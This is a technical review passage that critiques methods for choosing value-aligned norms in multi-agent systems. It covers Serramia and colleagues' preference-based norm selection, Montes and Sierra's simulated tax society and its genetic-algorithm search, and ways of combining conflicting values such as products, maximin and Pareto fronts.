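Serramia and colleagues write that their notion of dominance rewards excellence, so that a few excellent elements beat many mediocre ones, and that its suitability depends strongly on the context. It fits prizes and scholarships well, but they note that a decision maker might instead want above all to avoid incompetence. That aim seems closer to what people want from a rule book, where one terrible rule can do more harm than an excellent rule does good.

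### Strict priority

In 2020, Serramia and colleagues objected that choosing three safety norms over one free-movement norm goes against the society's preferences. This is true only if ranking free movement first means it has absolute priority. A traveller could rank free movement above safety and still want the airport to screen for explosives. The ranking doesn't record how much safety she would give up for free movement, so weights of 2 and 1 and weights of 7 and 1 both add information she never supplied.

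Strict priority is especially hard to accept when the method ignores how strongly a norm promotes a value. If n₁ were a norm that opened the border without checks for one minute a year, it would promote free movement and be incompatible with checking everyone all year round. It would therefore outrank the passport check, the security check and the customs form together, and the authority would have to drop all three. Serramia Amoros deals with part of this problem in a later version of the method, which uses labels to record how strongly a norm promotes or demotes a value.

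The 2020 method also requires that exclusive norms, which can't both be in force, never promote the same value. It therefore can't represent ordinary disagreements about how to achieve something. For example, permitting bicycles on the pavement protects cyclists and prohibiting them protects pedestrians, so both norms promote safety. The designer would have to split safety into two values or treat one of the norms as if it didn't promote safety.

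### The pull towards more rules

Size dominance makes sense only if every norm on the list does some good and no harm. Serramia and colleagues state this assumption and leave norms that demote values to future work. Under size dominance, the method adds norms until the constraints allow no more. This does not always lead to more restriction, since the norms could all be permissions, but a regulator's list often contains obligations.

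The border example hides the problem because its list of norms includes n₁, which amounts to having no checks. If n₁ were left off the list, no remaining norm would promote free movement, so the method would treat that value as irrelevant and select three safety norms. A society that cares most about free movement would then get every check that can fit into a sound norm system. The 2018 program with full demotion does better here, at least before the scaling that reverses its scores, because each check has a score of -1 and the best choice is to have no norms.

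Counting norms also ignores how many people each one affects. If the society ranks safety first, Serramia and colleagues report two best answers, which combine the security check and the universal customs form with either the identity card or the passport. Their constraints allow four more answers with the same score, because a customs form for only foreigners or only locals counts as much as one for everyone.

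Serramia and colleagues list minimality, simplicity and liberality among the aims of earlier work on norms for multi-agent systems. A designer who also wants a small norm system could give each norm a small penalty, but would then lose size dominance.

A more basic doubt is whether this ranking measures alignment with values. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, says that the 2020 definition of value alignment seems very different from the others in the literature because it focuses on preferences among norms.

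### Judging actions first

*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) returns to weighted sums. As in Serramia Amoros's thesis, it derives the degree to which a norm promotes a value from how praiseworthy an action is to do (d) and to skip (s). Doing and skipping an action can't both be praiseworthy or both be blameworthy. Obliging the action again gets (d − s) / 2, and prohibiting it gets the negative of that. Permitting it gets λ × (d − s) / 2, where the designer chooses λ between 0 and 1. Permissions count for nothing when λ is 0 and as much as obligations when λ is 1.

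Serramia and colleagues define the weight of a value, which they call its relevance, as 1 plus the relevances of all the lower ranks. Four values in a strict order therefore get 8, 4, 2 and 1, instead of the 4, 3, 2 and 1 of the 2018 method. They offer this formula as an example and say that there is no universal one.

The method is applied to the garbage game with civility ranked above timeliness. Civility has a relevance of 2, timeliness a relevance of 1, and λ is 1.

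| Norm | Civility (do, skip) | Timeliness (do, skip) | Degrees (civility, timeliness) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oblige agents to clean up garbage in their way | 0.8, 0 | -0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, -0.5 | 0.3 |
| Oblige agents to clean up all garbage they see | 1, 0 | -1, 1 | 0.5, -1 | 0 |
| Permit agents to kick garbage out of their way | -1, 1 | 1, -1 | -1, 1 | -1 |

No two of these norms can be in a sound system together, so the program selects the one that obliges agents to clean up only the garbage in their way. This choice looks sensible, and the 2020 method could not have produced it, because both obligations promote civility and would tie without degrees of promotion.

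But the ranking alone does not determine this answer. If civility has a relevance of R and timeliness has a relevance of 1, the scores are 0.4R − 0.5, 0.5R − 1 and 1 − R. When R is between 1 and 1.25, every score is negative and the best choice is to have no rule. When R is between 1.25 and 5, the best rule is to clean up garbage in the way, and when R is above 5, it is to clean up everything. Civility ranks above timeliness in all three ranges, so the choice of rule depends on the formula that set R to 2.

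This method also has the fault that Serramia and colleagues found in the 2018 method. Three norms that fully promote timeliness and are neutral on civility have a combined score of 3, so they beat a single norm that fully promotes civility and scores 2. They acknowledge that the approach is "inherently utilitarian" and that people may be unable to quantify how good a norm is for a value.

Permissions are another difficulty, because obliging a praiseworthy action always scores at least as well as permitting it, and strictly better when λ is below 1. This is fine for picking up litter, but not for actions that people should be free to take or leave. Serramia Amoros's formula for supererogatory acts helps with charity, where the act itself is admirable, but someone must decide which acts are supererogatory.

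### An illustration with survey data

Serramia and colleagues illustrate the 2023 method with answers from the 2017 European Values Study, a large survey of attitudes across Europe. They consider whether Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic should permit or prohibit justified divorce and adoption by homosexual couples. The example uses two values, religion and permissiveness.

The relevance of religion in each country is the share of respondents who called it important in their lives, and the relevance of permissiveness is the share who did not. The judgements of actions come from two other questions, which asked whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples and whether divorce can be justified. The judgement for religion is the average answer of religious respondents, and the judgement for permissiveness is the average answer of the others, both rescaled to run from -1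 to 1. Skipping an action gets the same judgement with the sign reversed.

| Country | Relevance of religion | Score for permitting adoption | Score for permitting divorce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Albania | 0.72 | -0.62 | -0.29 |
| Czech Republic | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

The program permits both in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibits both in Albania.

This is weak evidence for the method, because the values don't affect the result. The weights are the sizes of two groups and the judgements are the same groups' average answers, so each score is the country's average answer to the question, apart from rounding and missing answers, and can be calculated without reference to religion or permissiveness. The labels are also misleading. In Albania, the judgement assigned to permissiveness on adoption by homosexual couples is -0.58, because it is only the average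 answer of less religious Albanians.

The result also depends on which norms the designer considers. Serramia and colleagues leave out norms that would oblige people to adopt or divorce because these don't seem reasonable. With λ set to 1, as in their paper, obliging Swedes to divorce whenever it is justified would have scored 0.70, the same as permitting it, so the score alone would not have ruled out compulsory divorce.

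### Learning the numbers from comparisons

Someone has to supply the inputs to all these methods, and small changes in those inputs can change the result. If people rated the time lost by cleaning up garbage in their way at -0.8 and 0.8, instead of -0.5 and 0.5, the winning obligation would score 0, no better than having no rule.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) try to learn such numbers from comparisons. They show agents two sequences of actions and ask which serves each value better and which they prefer overall. The overall preferences contain information about trade-offs that a ranking lacks. Their algorithm learns one shared scoring function for each value and sorts the agents into groups with different weights. They have so far tested the method on synthetic decision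 problems. It assumes that a society nearly agrees on what its values mean and disagrees mainly about their importance. They give medicine as a field where this holds. The assumption would fail across the three countries in the survey, where religious respondents' judgement of adoption by homosexual couples ranges from 0.44 in Sweden to -0.64 in Albania. The learned scores also apply to sequences of actions, so a designer choosing norms would still have to work out what people would do under each norm.

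## Searching the numbers inside norms by simulation

A designer can simulate people to find out what they would do under a norm. In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2021) used simulations to choose the numbers inside norms, and they extended the method a year later. The designer sets a permitted range for each of these numbers, or parameters, and choosing a number for every parameter gives one norm system. A search algorithm then tests different norm systems on the simulated society, looking for one that serves a chosen value well.

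### The tax society

The designer first lists the variables that describe the society at a given moment, which together make up its state. Montes and Sierra's example has 200 agents. Its state consists of each agent's wealth and which fifth of the population the agent falls in when ranked by wealth. Each agent starts with between 0 and 100 coins, drawn uniformly at random.

Four norms apply at every step:

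1. Collection: each agent pays a percentage of its wealth into a common fund. Each fifth has its own rate, from 0 to 100%.
2. Redistribution: the fund grows by 5% and goes back to the agents. Each fifth gets a certain share of it, which its 40 members divide equally.
3. Detection: ten of the agents are evaders, who never pay voluntarily. The authorities catch each evader with a certain probability, which Montes and Sierra cap at 50% because tax enforcement is difficult.
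4. Fine: a caught evader pays the tax it owed plus a further fraction, from 0 to 100%, but never more than it has. (Their description doesn't specify whether this is a fraction of the tax or of the evader's wealth.)

The other 190 agents always pay, and evaders get a share of the fund like everyone else. Nobody works or spends, so wealth changes only through the norms.

For equality, the value function is the one from the village example:

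f_eq(s) = 1 − 2G(s), where G(s) = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the wealth of agent i in state s, n is the number of agents, x̄ is their average wealth and G is the Gini index. By fairness, Montes and Sierra mean that evaders should end up poor:

f_fair(s) = 2P(s) − 1

where P(s) is the proportion of evaders who are in the poorest fifth.

Without any norms, both scores follow from the starting conditions. Wealth spread evenly between 0 and 100 has a Gini index of about 1/3, so equality should score about 0.33. By chance, a fifth of the evaders should be in the poorest fifth, so fairness should score about -0.6. Montes and Sierra's simulations gave 0.34 and -0.59.

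This is an odd measure of fairness. If the authorities recovered every evaded coin and took nothing more, evasion would no longer pay. But the evaders would be spread across the wealth ranking like everyone else, so the score would still be about -0.6, the same as with no taxes at all. The formula also uses only rank, so an evader who is one coin poorer than the agents around it can count as much as one who has lost everything. Montes and Sierra note that the formula would need changing if there were more evaders than places in the poorest fifth. With 80 evaders and 40 places, for example, the highest possible score would be 0.

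Because initial wealth and detection depend on chance, the computer simulates the society 500 times under each norm system, for ten steps each time, and averages the grades of the final states. Estimating an average from random trials is called Monte Carlo sampling. If single-run grades have standard deviation σ, the estimate has a typical error of σ/√500, or about σ/22, and halving that error takes four times as many runs.

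### The genetic algorithm

Trying ten settings for each of the eleven free parameters would mean scoring 100 billion norm systems, so Montes and Sierra use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and breeds new ones from the best of them. A candidate here is a complete set of tax rates, shares, catching probability and fine. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It creates 100 candidates with random parameters inside the permitted ranges, and scores each one with 500 simulated runs.
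2. It draws two candidates at random and makes the higher-scoring one a parent. It does this again to find a second parent. This is called tournament selection.
3. It combines the parents by intermediate recombination. In the standard form of this method, if a parameter is a in one parent and b in the other, the child gets a + α(b − a), where α is a random number between −p and 1 + p. Montes and Sierra set p to 0.25. If the parents tax the richest fifth at 20% and 40%, the child's rate can be anything from 15% to 45%. Further adjustments keep the sum of the five redistribution shares at 1.
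4. Once there are enough children, they replace the old population, except that the five best old candidates take the places of the five worst children. This is called elitism, and it prevents the search from losing its best solution.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until a candidate scores above 0.9, or until 50 generations pass without a new best candidate, or until it reaches 500 generations.

Many genetic algorithms also mutate the children, making small random changes to them. Montes and Sierra leave out mutation because a child's parameters can already fall outside the range between its parents' values. If p were 0, every child would lie between its parents and the population could only become less varied.

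Each generation takes 50,000 runs of the society, so a full search could take 25 million. The two searches described here ended with scores of 0.95 and 0.93. The algorithm stops once a score reaches 0.9, so it did not try to improve on these results. Montes and Sierra call these solutions optimal, but they have not ruled out a higher-scoring norm system in the same family.

### Searching without a gradient

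Many optimization methods follow the gradient, which measures how much the score rises or falls when each parameter increases slightly. Montes and Sierra have no formula for the gradient, because the score is an average over simulated runs. In a single run, the fairness grade changes only when an evader enters or leaves the poorest fifth, and then it jumps by 0.2. Between jumps its slope is zero, so the search can't use it to choose a direction.

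They conclude that the score isn't differentiable, which is too strong as a general claim, since an average over many random runs can change smoothly even when each run's result jumps. But the slopes would still be difficult to estimate. Nudging each of the eleven free parameters in turn would require twelve scores, each averaged over 500 runs, and a small nudge may change the score by less than the sampling error.

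Starting with no norms and setting one parameter at a time can fail, because a parameter may have no effect until another one changes. For example, a fine has no effect if the authorities never catch anyone. Montes and Sierra advise against this shortcut unless the designer knows that each norm helps regardless of which others are in force, which is hard to know before finding the optimum.

A genetic algorithm is one of several methods that need only scores. Montes and Sierra also suggest simulated annealing, which keeps a single candidate and makes small random changes to it. It accepts every improvement and occasionally accepts a worse candidate, less often as the search goes on, so that it doesn't get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. This may suit cases where combining two good norm systems gives a bad one. For example, driving on the left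 and driving on the right both work, but a rule halfway between them would cause collisions.

Bayesian optimization would suit a slow simulator better. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far and tries settings where the model predicts a high score or its prediction is very uncertain. If one score took an hour to compute, a genetic algorithm with 100 candidates would need more than five years to run 500 generations on a single machine. Bayesian optimization can often find good values for a dozen parameters in a few hundred trials, although it usually becomes less effective as the number of parameters grows.

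### How the equality solution works

The searches produced these norm systems, with percentages listed from the poorest fifth to the richest:

| | Best found for equality | Best found for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27% | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66% |
| Shares of the fund | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13% | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9% |
| Probability of catching an evader | 44% | 45% |
| Fine | 61% | 56% |
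| Score | 0.95 | 0.93 |

An equality score of 0.95 corresponds to an average Gini index of 0.025, which is very close to perfect equality. A fairness score of 0.93 means that, on average, 96.5% of the evaders finish in the poorest fifth.

The next table shows what the norms do in one step to five agents who pay their taxes, each with the average wealth of its fifth. It ignores the small amount of tax that evaders fail to pay.

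| Fifth | Coins at the start | Equality: after tax | Equality: after payout | Fairness: after tax | Fairness: after payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 10 | 8.0 | 23.2 | 9.9 | 12.8 |
| Second | 30 | 21.3 | 38.0 | 21.0 | 54.2 |
| Middle | 50 | 37.0 | 51.5 | 31.5 | 92.1 |
| Fourth | 70 | 45.5 | 65.3 | 19.6 | 54.2 |
| Richest | 90 | 65.7 | 75.6 | 30.6 | 43.6 |

Under the equality norms, the tax rates are fairly similar, so richer agents pay more coins. The shares are also fairly similar, so most agents get back comparable amounts. Montes and Sierra explain the moderate rates as a compromise between moving enough money to narrow the gaps and not moving so much that rich and poor swap places.

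Among the five agents in the table, collection lowers the Gini index only from 0.320 to 0.315, and the payout then lowers it to 0.208. Collecting similar percentages from everyone hardly changes relative wealth. Inequality falls because the fund pays similar amounts to rich and poor. Montes and Sierra also wrote in 2021 that most of the fall in the index comes after collection and before the payout, but the table suggests otherwise.

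Repeating this step shrinks the remaining gaps. If everyone paid 27% and received an equal payout, differences between taxpayers would fall by 27% at each step, leaving about 4% of the original differences after ten steps. The evaders are the main exception, and most of them end up as the richest agents in a sample run that Montes and Sierra plot. There are only ten evaders, so this has little effect on the Gini index.

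### How the fairness solution works

The probability of catching evaders and the fine are almost the same in the two solutions, yet evaders end up among the richest agents in one and among the poorest in the other. Montes and Sierra infer that heavy fines can't be what makes evaders poor. On their account, the fairness norms take a lot of money from the upper fifths, where undetected evaders gather, and give it to the middle, where most agents are law-abiding. The poorest fifth pays almost no tax and gets almost nothing back, so evaders who fall into it have no way to recover.

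The last part of this explanation is convincing. The poorest fifth gets 2% of the fund, about 3 coins each in the first step, while members of the other fifths get between 13 and 61. But high taxes on the upper fifths take coins from an evader only if the authorities catch it, because undetected evaders don't pay tax. A caught evader in the richest fifth owes 66% of its wealth plus the fine, which is more than it has, whichever way the fine works. It loses all its coins and receives a payout of about 13, which puts it level with the poorest agents. An evader caught in the fourth fifth, where the tax rate is 72%, also loses all its coins, but its payout of about 35 leaves it above the poorest agents for now.

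So the solution does impose a very heavy penalty, but most of it comes from the tax rate. Redistribution then keeps the evader poor. This reading also fits Montes and Sierra's later calculation of each norm's contribution, which is nearly equal for redistribution, detection and the fine.

The fairness norms also impoverish many law-abiding citizens, as Montes and Sierra acknowledge. The poorest fifth has 40 members, and at most ten of them are evaders, so at least 30 have paid everything they owed and still get almost nothing from the fund.

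### What happens along the way

Montes and Sierra grade only the society's final state. They write that their approach "does not worry about how" the society got there, and they compare this to the view of a policy-maker who has set long-term targets.

The fairness solution shows how much this can leave out. In the first step, the average taxpayer in the middle fifth goes from 50 coins to 92. That puts the agent among the richest, so in the next step it pays 66% of its wealth and falls to about 44. Few people would want a tax code that nearly doubled their wealth one year and halved it the next, but these swings affect the score only if they change where the evaders finish.

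*Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) grades the transitions between states instead, much as Sierra, Osman and colleagues had done. This doesn't automatically solve the problem. Suppose the preference for a new state over the old one is simply the difference between their grades. The intermediate grades then cancel when the differences are added:

(f(s₁) − f(s₀)) + (f(s₂) − f(s₁)) + … + (f(sₙ) − f(sₙ₋₁)) = f(sₙ) − f(s₀)

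One society could have grades of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and another 0, -0.9, -0.9, -0.9, 0.8. Both have an average change of 0.2, although the second spends three steps at -0.9. The designer could distinguish them by averaging the grades themselves over the last four states, which gives 0.5 and -0.475, or by counting losses more heavily than gains.

### Changing the conditions

The length of the simulation can reverse the ranking of two norm systems. For example, a confiscation rule takes every coin from every taxpayer at each step and shares the fund equally. Each evader has a 50% chance of being caught and losing everything it has. By a rough calculation, this rule scores about 0.95 for equality after one step, while the genetic algorithm's solution scores less than 0.6. After ten steps, confiscation falls to about 0.91 and the other solution reaches 0.95. Confiscation falls behind because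 an evader who escapes keeps all its wealth and collects another full share of the fund each time.

Even after ten steps, the confiscation rule passes the threshold of 0.9, so the search could have stopped there and reported it as the answer. The model includes no penalty for confiscation. Agents don't work, so they can't work less when taxes rise. Money in the fund also grows by 5% while money left with the agents doesn't grow, so taxation makes the society richer however high the rates are.

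The effect of a solution also depends on how wealth is distributed at the start. If everyone began with 50 coins, having no norms would give a perfect equality score of 1. Introducing the equality solution would lower that score, because undetected evaders would end up richer than everyone else. A solution that works well for a society with a Gini index of 1/3 may therefore do harm in one that is already equal.

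The agents' behaviour is also fixed. The ten evaders keep evading whatever the penalty, whereas people who could choose might start paying. Montes and Sierra say they left out decision-making to keep the example simple, and they expect the best norms to depend on how agents reason and on the mix of agents in the society.

### Larger models and real policies

Adding norms makes the search harder because each one can bring several new parameters. Montes (2023) points out in her doctoral thesis, *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, that the whole search also has to restart whenever the designer adds a norm.

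In her follow-up method, Montes writes norms as if-then rules with priorities, so a new rule can override an old one without a rewrite. A program turns the rules into a game and predicts an equilibrium, a set of behaviours in which no agent would gain by changing only its own. In one example, two fishers compete for the same spots. The equality score is 0.50 if they can fight over a spot, 0.76 if whoever arrives first gets it, and 0.84 if one fisher can claim a spot in advance. This method lets agents respond to the rules, but Montes uses it here to compare three sets of rules, not to search over numbers.

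The equality formula also has a problem when there are only two agents, as in the fishers example. The Gini index for two agents can't go above 0.5 unless someone has negative wealth, so if one fisher took everything, 1 − 2G would be 0, which is supposed to mean that a state is neutral towards equality. A designer working with small groups would need to rescale the index.

*Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) keeps the parametric norms and uses evolutionary algorithms to optimize for several values at once. *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?* (Aguilera, Montes and colleagues, 2024) moves towards real policies. It simulates four districts of Barcelona with 100 agents, whose ages, incomes and rents follow the city's statistics. The agents have needs such as food, shelter and friendship, and in their free time they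 choose the actions that best meet their most urgent needs. Each run covers four months.

The model includes six norms that are in force or under discussion in Spain. Three provide unemployment benefit, a minimum income and housing for homeless people. The other three impose fines for sleeping on the street or for minor crimes, send people who can't pay to prison, and evict tenants who run out of money. Six norms have only 64 possible subsets, so Aguilera and colleagues simulated all of them, ten times each.

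The lowest Gini index, 0.405, came from adopting the three supportive norms and none of the punitive ones. The highest, 0.600, came from adopting every norm except unemployment benefit. On its own, unemployment benefit cut the proportion of agents in bankruptcy from 24% to 8%, while the imprisonment norm raised it to 37%.

Some of the smaller effects are less certain. The minimum income and the housing norm each appeared to increase the Gini index by about 3.5% when applied alone, even though the best subset contains both. That increase is about 0.017, and the standard deviation for the best subset was 0.018, so ten runs are weak evidence that either norm increases inequality. The model, which Aguilera and colleagues call a proof of concept, also assumes that everyone knows and obeys the norms and that the authorities apply them perfectly.

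This experiment combines a choice from a list with a score measured by simulation. It does not change the numbers inside the norms, such as the monthly benefit of 700 euros. Searching over those numbers with Montes and Sierra's settings would take 50,000 runs for each generation, compared with 640 for the whole Barcelona experiment.

A low Gini index is also a poor guide to whether homeless people are better off. *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (Aguilera, Osman and Curto, 2025) proposes judging policies by people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. A bicycle, for example, adds to someone's resources but not to their mobility if they can't ride it or the law forbids it. In Montes and Sierra's terms, this would mean replacing the Gini index with a value function that grades a state by the opportunities people have in it.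 Aguilera and colleagues are developing their simulation with charities and other experts in Barcelona, and suggest using questionnaires to ask homeless people what matters most to them.

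## Handling several values that conflict

Norms that serve one value well may serve another badly. In the tax society, Montes and Sierra found that the norms they had optimized for equality scored -0.28 on fairness, while those optimized for fairness scored 0.60 on equality. They then ran two more searches with the same genetic algorithm to optimize for both values at once.

| Norms | Equality | Fairness | Product score | Gini index | Evaders in the poorest fifth |
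|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 0.34 | -0.59 | -0.22 | 0.33 | 20% |
| Optimized for equality | 0.95 | -0.28 | -0.26 | 0.025 | 36% |
| Optimized for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 96.5% |
| Optimized for the product | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.145 | 94% |
| Optimized for the lower score | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 87% |

The last two columns convert the equality and fairness scores back into the quantities behind them.

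Montes and Sierra call a set of values compatible to degree d under a norm system if the system scores at least d on each value. Equality and fairness are compatible to degree 0.60 under the fairness norms but only to degree -0.28 under the equality norms.

Compatibility therefore depends on the norms as well as the values. The two value functions can both be high in the same state. If 190 taxpayers had 50 coins each and the ten evaders had 49, equality would be 0.998 and fairness would be 1. That state is hard to reach with these norms because the authorities can catch an evader at most half the time. Before deciding which value to sacrifice, a designer should check whether a missing norm or a tight limit is causing the conflict.

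Apart from giving one value strict priority, the designer has four main options:

- Aggregation: combine the values into one score and maximize it.
- A guaranteed minimum: accept only norm systems that score at least a set amount on every value.
- Maximin: choose the norm system whose lowest score is as high as possible.
- A Pareto set: find every norm system that can't do better on one value without doing worse on another, and choose among them afterwards.

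### Combining the values into one score

An aggregation function combines several grades into one. The simplest is a weighted average, which works like the weighted sums in the integer programs. If the weights of equality and fairness add up to 1, the fairness norms have the highest average in the table when equality's weight is below about 0.31, the product norms when it is between about 0.31 and 0.82, and the equality norms when it is above 0.83.

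Montes and Sierra multiplied the grades so that a state would score highly only if it supported both values. Grades of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as two grades of 0.5, but their product is 0.09, while the product of two grades of 0.5 is 0.25.

Multiplication goes wrong when both grades are negative. A state that scores -1 on both values would get a product of 1, the best possible score. Montes and Sierra therefore reverse the sign in that case:

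F(s) = −f_eq(s) × f_fair(s) if both grades are negative

F(s) = f_eq(s) × f_fair(s) otherwise

Even with this correction, the product can fall when one value improves. If fairness stays at -0.5 while equality rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the product falls from -0.1 to -0.4. In the table, the equality norms score higher on both values than having no norms, yet their product is lower, at -0.26 against -0.22. A designer can fix this by converting each grade f to (1 + f)/2, which runs from 0 to 1, before multiplying. With the average scores, this gives about 0.14 for no norms and 0.35 for the equality norms.

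Product scores are also hard to compare with scores for single values, because five scores of 0.8 multiply to only 0.33. Montes and Sierra say that an aggregation function preserves compatibility if the combined score is at least d whenever the values are compatible to degree d. A weighted average always preserves compatibility, but a product may not, since the product norms score 0.71 and 0.88 on the two values and only 0.66 on the product.

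The main objection to aggregation is that it hides a moral choice in a formula. Near the product norms, a fall of 0.01 in the Gini index is worth about 1.2 percentage points of evaders in the poorest fifth. Nobody chose this exchange rate, which results from multiplying the two grades and changes from one norm system to another.

The reply is that any way of picking one norm system involves a choice like this, and a formula at least lets people calculate the exchange rate and test how much it matters. Here the product norms have the best average of the five rows for any equality weight between about 0.31 and 0.82, so people who disagree quite strongly about the weights could still agree on the norms. If every small change in the weights produced a different answer, the designer would have good reason not to rely on a single formula.

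### Guaranteeing a minimum

The designer can instead require every value to reach a certain level. With a minimum of 0.7 for both values, the product and maximin norms qualify. If several norm systems pass, the designer can choose among them in other ways, such as maximizing one value while keeping a minimum for the others. For example, if at least 90% of evaders must end up in the poorest fifth, the product norms have the highest equality score of the systems in the table that meet this requirement.

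People can state a minimum in ordinary units, such as a Gini index below 0.2, and debate it without learning how the scores work. A minimum also suits values that a society is unwilling to trade away below some level.

A designer who doesn't know what is achievable may set a minimum that no norm system can meet, or one so low that it makes no difference. Searching for the highest minimum that all the values can meet together helps avoid both mistakes. In the tax society, this search reached 0.74, so a designer who wants 0.8 on both values probably has to change the set of available norms or accept a lower minimum for one of the values.

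The guarantee also applies only to averages. A norm system with an average fairness score of 0.74 may score much lower in some runs. If a bad outcome would be hard to reverse, the designer could require the minimum to hold in, say, 95% of runs.

### Raising the lowest score

Montes and Sierra define the compatibility-maximizing norm system as

N‡ = arg max over N of [the minimum over v of A(N, v)]

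where A(N, v) is the average score of norm system N on value v. Their search found a system scoring 0.74 on both values. Nothing in the formula requires equal scores, but a maximin search often ends with them. If one value were ahead, the search could usually adjust the norms to give up some of that lead and raise the other.

Compared with the product norms, the maximin norms lower the Gini index from 0.145 to 0.13, but they also lower the share of evaders in the poorest fifth from 94% to 87%. Under maximin, any gain in the lowest score justifies any loss in the higher one. Montes and Sierra concede that one could see this as little improvement over the product. Although the maximin norms score 0.74 for equality, few people would describe the result of a sample run as equal, because the society split into two clusters, one above 50 coins and one below, with all the evaders in the lower one.

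A more basic objection is that the result depends on how the designer scales each value. Suppose the designer decides that a fully fair tax code must also spare the innocent, so putting every evader in the poorest fifth scores only 0.5. This halves all the fairness scores. The lowest score is now 0.37 for the maximin norms, 0.44 for the product norms and 0.465 for the fairness norms, which reverses their order. Ranking by the product still gives the same order as before, since every product is also halved, but that order can change if the designer moves a scale's zero point.

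The designer could make each scale less arbitrary by giving 0 to the society without norms and 1 to the best score found for that value alone. The maximin norms would then score 0.66 for equality and 0.88 for fairness, and the product norms 0.61 and 0.97, so the maximin norms would still have the higher minimum. A new search on these scales would probably shift further towards equality. The scales would still depend on the starting point and the available norms. For example, adding a norm that made much greater equality possible would lower every existing equality score.

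Maximin can also miss an easy improvement. It ranks scores of 0.74 and 0.90 no higher than scores of 0.74 and 0.74, because both pairs have the same minimum. The designer can fix this by comparing the next-lowest scores whenever the lowest ones tie.

### Averaging before or after taking the minimum

The maximin search averages each value over all the runs and then takes the lower average. Taking the lower grade in each run and then averaging those grades can lead to a different choice. Suppose norm system A has two equally likely outcomes, and norm system B always has the same one:

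| | Equality | Fairness | Lower grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, second outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, every time | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A ranks higher by the minimum of the averages (0.5, against 0.4 for B), but B ranks higher by the average minimum (0.4, against 0 for A). A always fails completely on one of the two values, but the averages don't show this because it isn't always the same value.

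*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a similar example in which one policy has better averages than another on both objectives but a combined score of zero in every run. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) quotes the usual advice, which is to average each objective before combining them when "the policy will be used many times and return accumulates across episodes". *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) recommends combining the objectives before averaging when people care about single outcomes, as a patient does about their own treatment.

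A tax code for one country seems closer to the medical case, since its citizens live through one outcome and can't average it with others that might have happened. This counts against how Montes and Sierra applied maximin, which was to average each value across runs and then take the minimum. The average of each run's minimum can never be higher than the minimum of the averages, so their 0.74 is an upper limit on it. For example, if equality were 0.74 in every run and fairness were 0.6 in 30% of runs and 0.8 in the rest, both values would average 0.74, but the average minimum would be about 0.70.

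Their product search multiplies the grades in each run before averaging. The two searches therefore differ in when they average as well as in the formula, which makes it harder to tell why they produced different norms.

### Finding the Pareto set

One norm system dominates another if it scores at least as well on every value and better on at least one. The Pareto set contains every norm system that no other dominates, and their scores form the Pareto front. All four optimized systems in the tax table dominate having no norms, but none of the four dominates another. If the searches found the best available scores, the scores of these four systems are points on the front.

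Trying many weights can find more points, but it can miss some. Suppose three norm systems score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). None dominates another, yet no weighted average picks the third, because one of the first two always averages at least 0.5. The practical guide notes that random mixtures can fill such gaps. Tossing a coin between the first two systems gives an average of 0.5 on both values. But this has the same fault as norm system A. The guide also expresses doubt that patients would accept medicines chosen at random, and taxpayers would probably object to a tax code chosen that way.

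Evolutionary algorithms can search for the whole front at once. NSGA-II, one of the most widely used, works roughly like this:

1. It scores every candidate on each value separately.
2. It gives rank 1 to the candidates that no other dominates. It then sets these aside, gives rank 2 to the undominated candidates among the rest, and so on.
3. It breeds new candidates, preferring parents with better ranks. Among parents of equal rank, it prefers those whose scores have fewer close neighbours, which spreads the population along the front.
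4. It pools parents and children, keeps the best, and repeats.

Riad and colleagues applied this approach to the tax society in 2023 and gave different groups different values:

| Group | Value | Quantity to maximize |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Equality | Same formula as before |
| Poorest fifth | Low tax | 1 − the group's tax rate |
| Second fifth | None | None |
| Middle fifth | Fairness | Same formula as before |
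| Fourth fifth | Gain | The group's gain divided by the common fund |
| Richest fifth | Wealth | The group's share of all wealth |

One test used only equality and fairness, and the other used all five values. The number of evaders was random instead of fixed at ten.

Riad and colleagues compared NSGA-II with three other algorithms. SPEA2, like NSGA-II, ranks candidates by dominance. MOEA/DD combines dominance with many smaller searches, each aimed at a different balance of values. MOMBI2 ranks candidates by how well they perform across a range of such balances. The researchers ran each algorithm 30 times, with 500 generations per run.

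They measured the quality of the solutions with hypervolume and IGD+. Hypervolume is the area or volume between the solutions and a worst-case point, so higher is better. For example, if the worst case is (0, 0), solutions at (0.9, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.8) together cover an area of 0.52. IGD+ measures how far the solutions fall short of the best front that all the algorithms found together, so lower is better.

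| Algorithm | Hypervolume, two values | IGD+, two values | Hypervolume, five values | IGD+, five values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 0.904 | 0.056 | 0.322 | 0.109 |
| SPEA2 | 0.863 | 0.097 | 0.343 | 0.076 |
| MOEA/DD | 0.860 | 0.103 | 0.386 | 0.039 |
| MOMBI2 | 0.031 | 1.243 | 0.378 | 0.086 |

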